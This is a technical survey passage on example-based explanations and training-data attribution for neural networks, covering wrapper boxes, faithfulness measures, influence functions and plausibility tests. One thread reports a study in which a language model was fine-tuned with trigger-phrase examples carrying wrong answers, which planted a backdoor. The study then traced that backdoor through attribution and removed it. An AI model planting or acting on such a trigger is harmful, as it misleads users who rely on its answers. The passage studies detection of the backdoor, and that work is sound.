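*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) judges the faithfulness of example-based explanations by completeness, which requires an explanation to include all the training examples that support the prediction. If a model uses n examples to make a prediction and shows m of them, the explanation is fully faithful when m = n. When the model uses many examples, showing them all overwhelms the reader, but showing only a few makes the explanation less faithful. Using only a few examples to make the prediction avoids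 both problems but may reduce accuracy.

A wrapper box is a way to take this last option. The developer trains a network as usual, takes its representations from just before the output layer, and gives them to a simple classic model, which makes the prediction. Su and colleagues tried three classic models:

- a vote of the five nearest neighbors by Euclidean distance
- a decision tree, which sorts examples into groups ("leaves") by a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the majority label of the input's leaf
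- clustering, with as many clusters as there are labels, which gives the input the label of the nearest cluster center

The tests used three language models and two tasks: detecting toxic statements, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing the network's own output layer.

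| Task | Network | Network's accuracy | Five neighbors | Decision tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | BART | 80.85 | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| Toxic statements | DeBERTa | 82.77 | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Toxic statements | Flan-T5 | 81.38 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Sentence pairs | BART | 90.28 | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| Sentence pairs | DeBERTa | 91.75 | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
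| Sentence pairs | Flan-T5 | 90.85 | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

None of the accuracy changes for the five-neighbor vote was statistically significant. With DeBERTa, however, the share of toxic statements the system caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3% with five neighbors and to 62.1% with the decision tree. Most statements in the data are benign, so a system can miss more toxic ones and still be as accurate if it raises fewer false alarms.

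The three classic models need very different numbers of examples for a complete explanation. The nearest-neighbor vote needs five. The decision tree for toxic statements had at most eight leaves for 6,980 training statements, so the average leaf held at least 870. In the clustering of sentence pairs, the smallest cluster held about 169,000 pairs. Nobody could read that many, although the model's prediction rule is the simplest of the three. *GraphNNK* reduces the number of examples needed by giving many neighbors a weight of exactly zero, so a complete explanation can leave them out.

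Showing fewer than five neighbors can produce the same contradiction as in the obj/det example. In one of Su and colleagues' cases, the correct label was harmful for a statement that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The closest training statement made nearly the same claim about society's obligations and was also labeled harmful, but the five-neighbor model predicted benign, so at least three of the other four neighbors must have been benign. A user who saw only the closest statement would have a good reason for the correct answer but none for the model's prediction.

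When there isn't room for all the neighbors, Su and colleagues suggest showing the closest ones whose label matches the prediction. This removes the contradiction but also hides the evidence against the prediction. A user would see the same kind of list after a vote of three to two as after a unanimous one. Predicting from a single neighbor avoids this problem, since that neighbor is the whole explanation and its label is always the prediction. In Su and colleagues' early experiments, results were fairly similar for one, three, five, seven and nine neighbors, so using only one may make little difference to the results.

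The method also worked with larger language models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, but Su and colleagues changed how it finds neighbors. They first fitted a standard weight-based classifier to each model's representations, then searched for neighbors among that classifier's output scores. On a two-label toxicity task, two statements on unrelated subjects are therefore neighbors if they get the same score. Showing all five neighbors is still faithful, but there is little reason to expect them to resemble the input.

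A wrapper box explains its own predictions and not those of the network inside it, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. The two can disagree on individual inputs even when they are equally accurate. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) ran a nearest-neighbor vote on each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image network, and both the accuracy and the retrieved examples depended on the layer. On small color photographs, layers 16 and 19 gave about the same accuracy as the network, while layer 15 was much less accurate. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first layers retrieved images with similar colors, and the middle layers retrieved cars with similar hoods and headlights. The deepest layers retrieved vehicles more generally, including some that looked quite different. Each list fully explains the vote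 at its own layer but not the prediction of the original network, which passes the image through all the layers and then applies learned weights.

Even a complete list of neighbors does not show which of their features mattered, as with the place names retrieved for "Air France". Six of the ten neighbors that Dong and colleagues retrieved for the car at layer 14 were blue, so they suggest that color played a secondary role. But the blue cars may also have had the right shape. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) notes the same problem in ordinary nearest-neighbor classifiers. It proposes comparing the nearest examples of the predicted class with the nearest examples of the other class, and crediting the features on which the two groups differ most.

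Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, keep the network's own predictions and try to make them easier to explain. A second model predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to a few training examples. They measure faithfulness as the share of test inputs on which the two models predict the same label. On four small datasets, agreement was low when the second model was fitted to an already trained network and could use only a few examples. Using the example-based model to make the predictions made agreement perfect by definition but lowered accuracy. Training both models together gave high agreement and kept accuracy close to the ordinary network's. Agreement is weaker evidence than completeness, because two models can reach the same label in different ways. But a user can check it for any input without knowing the right answer, and a disagreement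 shows that the explanation has failed.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, also test explanations from the outside, with two measures that work for many kinds of explanation. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for an input x and e(x) the explanation given for it. Both measures compare x with another input x′, drawn at random from those the system will meet in use:

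- consistency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)
- sufficiency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′

In their example, a model labels a landscape photograph as savannah because it "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the model to label other photographs with this explanation as savannah too. Sufficiency requires that label for every photograph that contains a zebra, even one whose own explanation mentions a baobab tree. The score for a whole system is the average over inputs. Average consistency equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the prediction, choosing each label as often as it occurs with that explanation.

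For nearest neighbors, the explanation is the retrieved example, so consistency measures how often inputs that retrieve the same example get the same prediction. In the obj/det case, suppose the inputs are unit vectors spread evenly over the directions from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The det example is nearest for every input more than 45 degrees from (1, 0), but the summed score gives the prediction det only beyond 63.4 degrees. So 41% of the inputs that retrieve the det example get the prediction obj. Average consistency is 0.52 for inputs that retrieve the det example, 1 for the others, and 0.76 overall. The overall average is 0.99 if a softmax at scale 64 is applied before summing, and exactly 1 if the model copies the nearest neighbor's label.

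Sufficiency needs a rule for when a retrieved example "applies" to another input, and Dasgupta and colleagues give two. Under the first, an example applies to the inputs that have it as their nearest neighbor. Sufficiency then equals consistency if the system always shows the nearest neighbor, but a person can't check whether the example applies without access to all the examples. Under the second, an example applies to every input within a fixed distance of it. This is easier to check, but the score depends on the distance chosen. In the obj/det case, an input that retrieves the det example and gets the prediction det has a sufficiency of 1 at a distance of 0.3. This falls to 0.65 at a distance of 0.7, because the larger region includes inputs that the summed score labels obj.

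High consistency does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system shows one fixed obj example for every obj prediction and one fixed det example for every det prediction. Its consistency is 1, although the examples have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions. Any system that shows only examples whose label matches the prediction also has a consistency of 1, because the label alone reveals the prediction. Filtering neighbors by label, as Su and colleagues suggest for short lists, therefore guarantees a perfect score whether or not the remaining neighbors influenced the prediction.

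The measures also can't confirm the faithfulness of explanations that rarely repeat. If a nearest-neighbor model shows all k neighbors that voted, its consistency is 1 by definition, but confirming this by observation requires several inputs with the same set of neighbors. A training set of 204,585 links has about 3 × 10²⁴ possible sets of five. Dasgupta and colleagues found that estimating the consistency of nearest-neighbor models took more samples as k or the training set grew. They also proved that if explanations never repeat in a sample, no amount of such data can always distinguish a system whose true score is 1 from one whose true score is 0.5. For a long list of neighbors, knowing how the model computes its predictions is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than these scores.

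### Neighbors retrieved for a weight-based model

The case for faithfulness is weaker for neighbors found after a weight-based model makes its prediction, because the model computes its score from learned weights, not from similarities to training examples. The neighbors may still reflect how the network arranges its inputs, but showing this requires separate evidence.

The parser's results are some evidence against relying on cosine similarities as explanations. After the parser was trained with weights, switching to cosine similarities for the predictions lowered its average UAS by six points. The switch must therefore have changed the chosen head for at least 6% of words on average, and for at least 36% in Russian, so the similarities can't fully explain the predictions made with the weights.

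The best evidence for such neighbors is in *IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). For each test input, the researchers took the 100 training examples with the highest cosine similarity and trained a new model on those alone. On movie reviews, the new models made the same prediction as the fully trained model for 98.6% of inputs, compared with 28% for models trained on 100 random examples. The 28% figure is low partly because the researchers had removed inputs that such models usually got right. They call the 98.6% figure "sufficiency", a term Dasgupta and colleagues use in a different sense.

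This result shows that the neighbors contain enough information to reproduce the prediction, but their labels alone may explain it. A trained classifier tends to place inputs with the same label close together, so most of the 100 neighbors probably had the predicted label. A model trained almost entirely on positive reviews will classify nearly any review as positive. Another result from Gu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models on small groups of examples from all parts of the similarity ranking. Models trained on examples below the point where agreement dropped most matched the original prediction at most 8.3% of the time on average. With only two possible labels, these models nearly always predicted the opposite one, as they would if the less similar examples mostly had that label. A comparison with 100 randomly chosen examples of the predicted label would show whether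 similarity adds anything beyond the label.

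## Similarity and influence: whether a near example had an effect in training

In a weight-based model, training examples can affect a prediction only through the learned weights. Searching for the examples that affected those weights often gives different results from searching for the examples that resemble the input.

### Similar examples without influence, and the reverse

A nearest neighbor with many near-copies in the training data may have almost no influence of its own. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that removing one example from a cluster of near-copies might hardly change the model, even if removing the whole cluster would change it noticeably.

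*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how much training on a record changed the model's result on that record. The effect averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. The most influential training example had on average 9.1 times as much influence as the next one for unique records, but only 1.3 times as much for records with near-duplicates, where several examples shared the influence.

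A training example can also have a large influence without resembling the input. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish. For one photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs, although the network represented them very differently from the fish. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) explains that examples of one class can provide contrastive evidence for another. To recognize pictures without a cat, for instance, a classifier has to learn what cats look like, and it learns that from pictures with cats.

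Training examples similar to a new input can even have taught the model the opposite of what it did. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. Of these, 500 were marked "Review Set", contained a trigger phrase and had a wrong answer. Another 500 were marked "Practice Set" and contained the same phrase, but had the right answer. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer to 81% of new "Review Set" questions with the trigger. A search for the cause by similarity of representations retrieved 21% of the harmless "Practice Set" examples, compared with 10% for random selection. Those examples share the trigger with the new questions, but they taught the model to answer correctly.

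### Measures based on gradients

The direct way to measure the influence of a training example z on an input x is leave-one-out retraining:

influence = L(x) after training without z − L(x) after training on everything

Here the loss L(x) is −log of the probability that the model gives to a label. To explain a prediction, we use the predicted label. The influence of z is positive if removing z makes the model less confident in its prediction. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that measuring the influence of all n training examples requires training n + 1 models, so researchers usually estimate it from gradients.

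The gradient of the loss has one number for each of the model's parameters: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g_x be the gradient for the input and g_z the gradient for the training example. One small training step on z moves the parameters by −η g_z, where η is the step size. This changes the loss on x by about −η (g_x · g_z). If g_x · g_z is large and positive, training on z makes the model more confident about x. Four common relevance measures build on this:

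- gradient dot product (grad-dot): g_x · g_z
- gradient cosine (grad-cos): (g_x · g_z) / (‖g_x‖ ‖g_z‖)
- influence function: I(x, z) = g_xᵀ H⁻¹ g_z
- relative influence: I(x, z) / √I(z, z)

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) proposed comparing inputs by their gradients, using gradients of the network's output instead of its loss. According to *Neural Random Projection* (2020), the idea is that if the network treats two inputs as similar, changing its parameters should affect both outputs similarly.

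The influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimates how the loss on x would change if z had slightly more or less weight and the model were fully retrained. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang interpret its inverse as accounting for the "resistance" of the other training examples. If a parameter change that lowers the loss on z would greatly increase the loss on the others, multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces z's influence. Dividing I(x, z) by n gives the estimated rise in the loss on x from removing z.

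*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduced relative influence because influence functions often select outliers and mislabeled examples, whose large gradients affect the whole model. Relative influence divides an example's influence on one prediction by the size of its effect on the whole model. The paper compared the two methods on an image classifier, using each to select the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Judging by the classifier's probabilities, the images chosen by relative influence were much more typical of their classes. The classifier gave them an average probability of 0.928 for their own label, compared with 0.511 for the images chosen by influence functions.

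The measures can disagree in a model with two parameters. Let g_x = (1, 1) and H = diag(4, 0.5), so that H⁻¹ = diag(0.25, 2).

| Training example | Gradient | Grad-dot | Grad-cos | Influence function | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| R | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 0.71 | 4.00 | 1.41 |

Grad-dot ranks P first because P's gradient is long. The influence function ranks R first because R moves the model in a direction that raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. Grad-cos and relative influence, which both correct for length, rank Q first.

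### What similarity leaves out

The last layer of a weight-based classifier shows how these measures relate to ordinary similarity. Let e be the model's error on an example, meaning its predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the label and 0 everywhere else. For the weights of the last layer,

g_x · g_z = (h_x · h_z) × (e_x · e_z)

where h is the representation that enters the layer. The dot product h_x · h_z is the similarity that a nearest-neighbor search would use. The factor e_x · e_z depends on the labels and on how well the model fits each example.

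Suppose a model gives a photograph of a fish a probability of 0.9 for "fish" and 0.1 for "dog", so its error is (−0.1, 0.1). The model gives a similar training fish, with h_x · h_z = 50, a probability of 0.99 for "fish". Its error there is (−0.01, 0.01), and grad-dot is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1. It gives a dissimilar training dog, with h_x · h_z = −5, a probability of only 0.6 for "dog". Its error there is (0.4, −0.4), and grad-dot is −5 × −0.08 = 0.4. The dog scores four times as high as the training fish, partly because the model's error on the training fish is so small.

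The Hessian can change the result further. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using pixel values. Because these values are never negative, leaving out the Hessian would make every training 7 seem to help the model recognize a 7 and every 1 seem to hinder it. When they included the Hessian, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

Li and colleagues show that the dot product between representations equals an artificial kind of influence, the effect on x of one training step that raises the model's output for z, whatever z's label is. It leaves out z's training error and the behavior to be explained. To test how much this missing information matters, they looked for training examples with corrupted answers, which made up a tenth of the data for Qwen3-8B. Ranking by similarity had an average precision of 0.100, about the same as random ranking, where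 1 is perfect. Adding both pieces of information raised the score to 0.984, but neither was enough alone.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Influence functions are linear approximations, so they are most accurate for small changes. For example, a model that fits a single number θ to the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing the average of (θ − y)²/2 learns their mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers θ to 2, a change of −2. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change is −6/4 = −1.5. Removing both the 3 and the 10 changes θ by −2.5, but the estimate is −1.25.

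With thousands of training values, the error would be tiny for one removal but not for a large group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard estimate for a group adds up the estimates for its members, so it can't capture interactions among them. The 2019 experiments on group effects removed between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and the estimates were usually too small.

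Koh and Liang found that estimates of a single example's influence closely matched leave-one-out retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images. A close match was easier to get for this network because they continued training it without each image instead of retraining it from scratch.

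Li and colleagues compared the effects of removing training examples with the effects of giving them slightly more weight, which is the change that influence functions approximate. They found a much weaker relationship in a small convolutional network than in a linear classifier of clothing images. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the linear classifier, τ fell from 0.98 to 0.77 as the change in weight grew. For the network, it was −0.05 and 0.06 at the two sizes of change they report. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of reweighting would therefore have been almost useless for predicting the effect of removal in that network.

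One possible cause, noted in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), is that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Another is that the result of leave-one-out retraining varies with the random choices made during training, so the target of the estimate is itself uncertain. Averaging out this variation requires training many models. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models, using 50 random seeds, to measure the effect of removing each of just 50 sequences from a small language model's training data.

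Other methods use retraining more efficiently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, a method that trains many models on random subsets of the training data. A linear regression then predicts a model's output on a test input based on which examples were in its training subset, and each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. Another method, TRAK, takes less compute and gives estimates of comparable quality, using the gradients of only a few trained models.

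Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the kind of text that taught a language model something. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with one kind of sentence removed, such as those containing reflexives like "himself". They selected the test pairs for which only the model trained on the full corpus preferred the grammatical sentence ("The boy hurt himself") to the ungrammatical one ("The boy hurt herself"). The removed sentences had presumably taught that model the difference, so a good influence estimate should rank them highly.

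In the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten sentences retrieved by the best methods were relevant for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% were for reflexives. For facts, the highest share was 35%. Most of the other retrieved sentences were still indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the retrieved sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. The version that ignored the Hessian was consistently the weakest. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, found the reflexives perfectly.

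These scores are somewhat better than we should expect when explaining everyday predictions, because the researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct and the incorrect version of a sentence. An everyday prediction doesn't come with such a matched pair, and for reflexives, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

### Comparing similarity and influence on BERT

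In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked whether similarity measures that need little compute could replace gradient-based ones. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks: judging whether a movie review is positive (SST-2, 6,920 training examples) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (10,000 examples from MNLI). Accuracy was 90.6% on SST-2 and 71.2% on MNLI.

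They first compared how the measures ranked 500 training examples for each of 100 test inputs. Influence functions agreed closely with grad-dot, and relative influence with grad-cos, which suggests that the Hessian made little difference in these models. Similarity measures correlated only modestly with gradient-based ones. The researchers then took 50 test inputs, removed the 50 or 500 training examples that each measure ranked highest, and retrained the model. The table gives the average change in the probability of the originally predicted label. Representer points, another gradient-based measure, multiply similarity by the training example's error.

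| Measure | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
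| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Grad-dot | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Grad-cos | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

Removing 500 examples had a large effect whichever measure chose them, and the similarity measures were competitive. This is good evidence that the nearest examples matter as a group, but weak evidence about any one of them. Removing the 50 nearest reviews by Euclidean distance lowered the probability no more than removing 50 at random. On MNLI, removing the 50 examples chosen by influence functions had about the same effect as removing random ones, while removing the 50 nearest neighbors had a somewhat larger effect.

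The researchers also looked for the cause of a known mistake. Models trained on MNLI often predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. The researchers took inputs on which BERT had made this mistake from HANS, a dataset built to expose it. They then measured the word overlap between the two sentences in the highest-ranked training example for each input. The average overlap was 0.56 for cosine neighbors, 0.43 for influence functions and 0.40 for random examples.

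Whether a measure corrected for vector length mattered more than whether it used gradients. Similarity appeared to do better than influence overall, but relative influence and grad-cos both reached 0.55, while the plain dot product between representations reached only 0.44. High overlap also doesn't prove that the retrieved examples caused the mistake, because the inputs themselves have high overlap and a similarity search would tend to retrieve examples that share it.

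Pezeshkpour and colleagues used SST-2 training examples as inputs and checked how often each measure ranked the same example first. Cosine similarity always did, grad-cos did 95.9% of the time, and influence functions did 0.01% of the time. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* argues that an example need not be the most influential one for its own copy unless the model memorizes its training data. The test therefore suits similarity, but failing it doesn't show that a measure is wrong about influence.

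The researchers also repeated the ranking with an untrained network, since a measure that reflects what the model learned should rank the examples differently. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero for the similarity measures. For influence functions on SST-2 it was −0.296, which the researchers thought might mean that gradient measures without a correction for length are inferior.

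Similarity is also much faster to compute than influence, taking about 0.2 seconds for the whole test set. Storing the full Hessian for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so the researchers approximated it for part of the network. With the top five layers, influence took about five minutes per test input, or six days for the 1,821 test reviews. With only the last layer, it took less than 0.01 seconds per input. All the removal and HANS results come from the last-layer version.

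Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, fine-tuned three small language models on only the examples that influence functions or grad-dot had ranked highest. The results were no better than with randomly chosen examples. Lack of variety may be the reason, because more diverse sets worked better.

### Agreement among twelve methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, extended the comparison to newer language models. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, math, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared 12 methods on 1,000 documents. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, three used word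 overlap, and two used separate embedding models, which turn text into vectors without involving the model being explained.

They measured agreement in three ways:

- rank correlation, which compares two methods' complete rankings of the documents for an input
- representational alignment, which compares the patterns of similarity that two methods find among the documents
- pairwise predictability, which tests whether one method's scores for two documents predict which of them the other method ranks higher (guessing gives 0.5)

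The methods mostly grouped by the information they used. Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible, and correlations overall were considerably lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues found for BERT. Pairwise predictability was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between word overlap and embeddings. This pattern varied little across models and datasets.

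The families seem to disagree because they retrieve documents that are similar in different ways. Word-overlap methods often matched repeated phrases in the prompts, such as instructions to adopt a persona. Gradient and embedding methods more often found documents with a similar kind of answer, sometimes with no topic in common. For example, some of their neighborhoods contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

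These results seem to conflict with the BERT experiment, where removing examples by similarity worked about as well as removing them by influence. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that many uses only require two methods to agree on which of two documents matters more, not on the whole ranking. They leave testing this to later work. This explains the conflict better within families than across them, because pairwise predictability across families was also low.

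Even within a family, predictability may overstate how easily one method can replace another. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate regression for each input, and a regression can fit a reversed ranking as well as a matching one. Suppose one method ranks three documents in the order 1, 2, 3 for two inputs, while another ranks them 1, 2, 3 for the first input and 3, 2, 1 for the second. The rank correlations are 1 and −1, which average to zero, but predictability is perfect for both inputs. Schoenegger and Roth found negligible rank correlation but high predictability between simple gradient similarity and the influence function, which suggests that the two rankings tended to agree for some inputs and to be reversed for others. Anyone substituting one method for the other would need to know when to reverse the ranking.

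A simpler explanation for similar performance across families is that different examples can produce the same score. Thousands of training reviews may support a positive prediction, so two methods could remove different sets of 500 and lower its probability by the same amount. In the HANS test, any training example with high word overlap counts as a success, so two methods can both score 0.56 without retrieving any of the same examples.

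### What a user can infer from a near example

The cricketers retrieved for "Tom Moody" show that the trained network represents this name much like theirs, and that the training data contains such names with the person label. If most of the nearest examples have the predicted label, the removal results on SST-2 suggest that those examples supported the prediction as a group. The user can't infer that the label would have been different without Ian Botham, or that names missing from the list had less effect.

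A single example is more likely to matter if the training data contains few others like it. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether patients would return to the hospital, using data from about 20,000 patients, only four of whom were children. Three of the four had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

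An instance-based model gives the user more information about the prediction but not about training. In the parser by Ouchi and colleagues, each link in the support set also helped train the encoder, and that contribution is as hard to measure as it would be in a weight-based model.

The difference matters most when people use retrieved examples to assign credit or blame, for instance to pay the author of a training text or delete a record that seems to have caused an error. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence estimates could lead to unfair payments or the removal of harmless data, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) advises against treating such estimates as conclusive about individual examples. Retraining without the selected examples is a stronger test. In the experiment with the trigger phrase, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of the training data ranked highest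 by their best gradient-based method. The share of wrong answers fell from 81% to 5%, about the same level as when they removed all the poisoned examples. Three other gradient-based methods found few of the poisoned examples, and removing their selections left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged.

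## Plausibility: tests of whether a retrieved example looks like a reason

How convincing a training example looks to people may not match how much it influenced training. The direct way to measure plausibility would be to have people rate how good a reason each training example is for each prediction, then compare a system's choices with those ratings. Gu and colleagues call this unrealistic. Their movie review task had 67,349 training reviews, so rating all of them for 100 test reviews would take about 6.7 million judgments. In 2023 they found no dataset of such ratings, although several datasets of highlighted words existed.

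Researchers therefore use proxies, which are properties that a program can check and that a convincing example ought to have. Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests for such properties, which they describe as minimal requirements. A relevance measure that fails any of them is a poor choice for explanations, but passing all three does not guarantee that the retrieved examples will be convincing.

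### Three minimal tests

The model randomization test, which Hanawa and colleagues adapted from earlier work on highlighting, checks faithfulness. It compares a trained network with a copy whose parameters are still random. The relevance measure ranks all the training examples for the same input, once with each network. Because the two networks work very differently, the rankings should differ too, with a correlation close to zero. A search among raw pixels fails the test because it gives the same ranking both times, a correlation of one.

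The identical class test assesses plausibility by requiring the top-ranked training example to have the label that the model predicted for the input. If the model predicts "cat" and the top-ranked example is a similar image labeled "dog", the example does not look like a reason for the prediction.

The identical subclass test is stricter because it requires the top-ranked example to come from the same latent subclass as the input. Suppose a model learns only to separate animals from vehicles, and it correctly labels a photograph of a cat as an animal. If the top-ranked example is a frog, the explanation becomes "this is an animal because this cat resembles a frog", which looks like a poor reason even though the frog has the right label. To pass the test, the example must be another cat, although the model never learned that cats are a category.

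To run this test, Hanawa and colleagues took datasets with several classes and randomly merged the classes into two groups. They trained a model to predict only the group, then checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. They used only inputs the model classified correctly, since a wrong prediction rules out a match.

### Results by relevance measure

The experiments covered six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR10), questions sorted by the kind of answer they need (TREC), news headlines (AGNews), and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear classifier and at least one neural network. They repeated every test ten times, each time training on a random subset of the data and drawing 500 test inputs.

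The table gives the average share of inputs that passed. "All layers" means the representation joins the vectors from every hidden layer. The Fisher kernel resembles the influence function but replaces the Hessian with a related matrix.

| Relevance measure | Applied to | Randomization test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
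| Euclidean distance | Last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance | All layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine similarity | Raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine similarity | Last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity | All layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product | Raw input | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product | Last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
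| Dot product | All layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Gradients | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Gradients | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Gradients | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Grad-dot | Gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Grad-cos | Gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Grad-cos, the cosine similarity between gradients, scored best on both plausibility tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. The dot product, influence functions, the Fisher kernel and grad-dot did badly, mainly because they favor training examples with very long vectors.

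For example, the model correctly labeled the AGNews headline "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" as world news. Grad-cos retrieved another world news headline, about a poll in which Bush led Kerry by two points. Last-layer cosine similarity retrieved a science and technology headline about a hurricane near the Bahamas, and influence functions retrieved a sports headline about the death of a Greek judoka.

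The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the subclass test, grad-cos scored at least 0.97 on handwritten digits but only 0.39 to 0.54 on CIFAR10, depending on the model. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected score of a random choice as 1/C for C equally common classes, which is 0.10 for CIFAR10. A stricter baseline picks at random among the training examples with the predicted label. When C classes of equal size are merged into two groups, this baseline succeeds 2/C of the time, which is 0.20 for CIFAR10 and 0.50 for the four classes of AGNews. The neural network's last-layer cosine score of 0.54 on AGNews is barely above this baseline, and grad-cos's 0.65 is only moderately above it.

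Grad-cos's lead on the subclass test also depends on which models are averaged. Its average covers seven neural networks and six linear classifiers, while the averages for hidden-layer measures cover only the seven networks, because linear classifiers have no hidden layers. On the seven networks alone, grad-cos averages 0.72 and all-layer cosine similarity averages 0.74.

On the same seven networks, cosine similarity scores an average of 0.64 on the subclass test, whether it compares raw inputs or last-hidden-layer activations. On the class test, it averages 0.61 with raw inputs and 0.89 with the last hidden layer. Training therefore brought examples with the same label together in the last layer, but did not make that layer better than the raw input at telling subclasses apart.

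The randomization test rules out searches among raw inputs, but its standard is lenient. Hanawa and colleagues rejected measures whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on some datasets. They accepted last-layer cosine similarity, which had a correlation of 0.60 on the Segment data. Unrelated rankings should give values between about −0.09 and 0.09.

Hanawa and colleagues also ran a stricter version of each test that required all of the top ten examples to match, as a user shown a list might expect. Grad-cos still passed the class test for 92% of CIFAR10 inputs with both neural networks. It passed the subclass test for 86% of inputs with the MNIST network but for only 1% and 6% with the two CIFAR10 networks, where nearly every list contained at least one example from another subclass.

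### Why grad-cos nearly always passes the class test

For a linear classifier, the near-perfect class score follows from the algebra. The classifier works like the last layer of a network, with the input x in place of the representation h. Let e again be the error, or residual. The gradient for the weights of label c is e_c x, where e_c is the error's entry for that label. For an input x and a training example z with input x_z and error e_z, this gives

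g · g_z = Σ_c (e_c x) · (e_{z,c} x_z) = (e · e_z)(x · x_z)

The norm of each gradient is ‖e‖ ‖x‖, so dividing by both norms gives

grad-cos = cos(e, e_z) × cos(x, x_z)

The second factor is ordinary cosine similarity, and the first depends on the labels. An error vector is negative at the label and positive everywhere else. The calculation uses the correct label for a training example and the predicted label for the input being explained, because that input's correct label is unknown.

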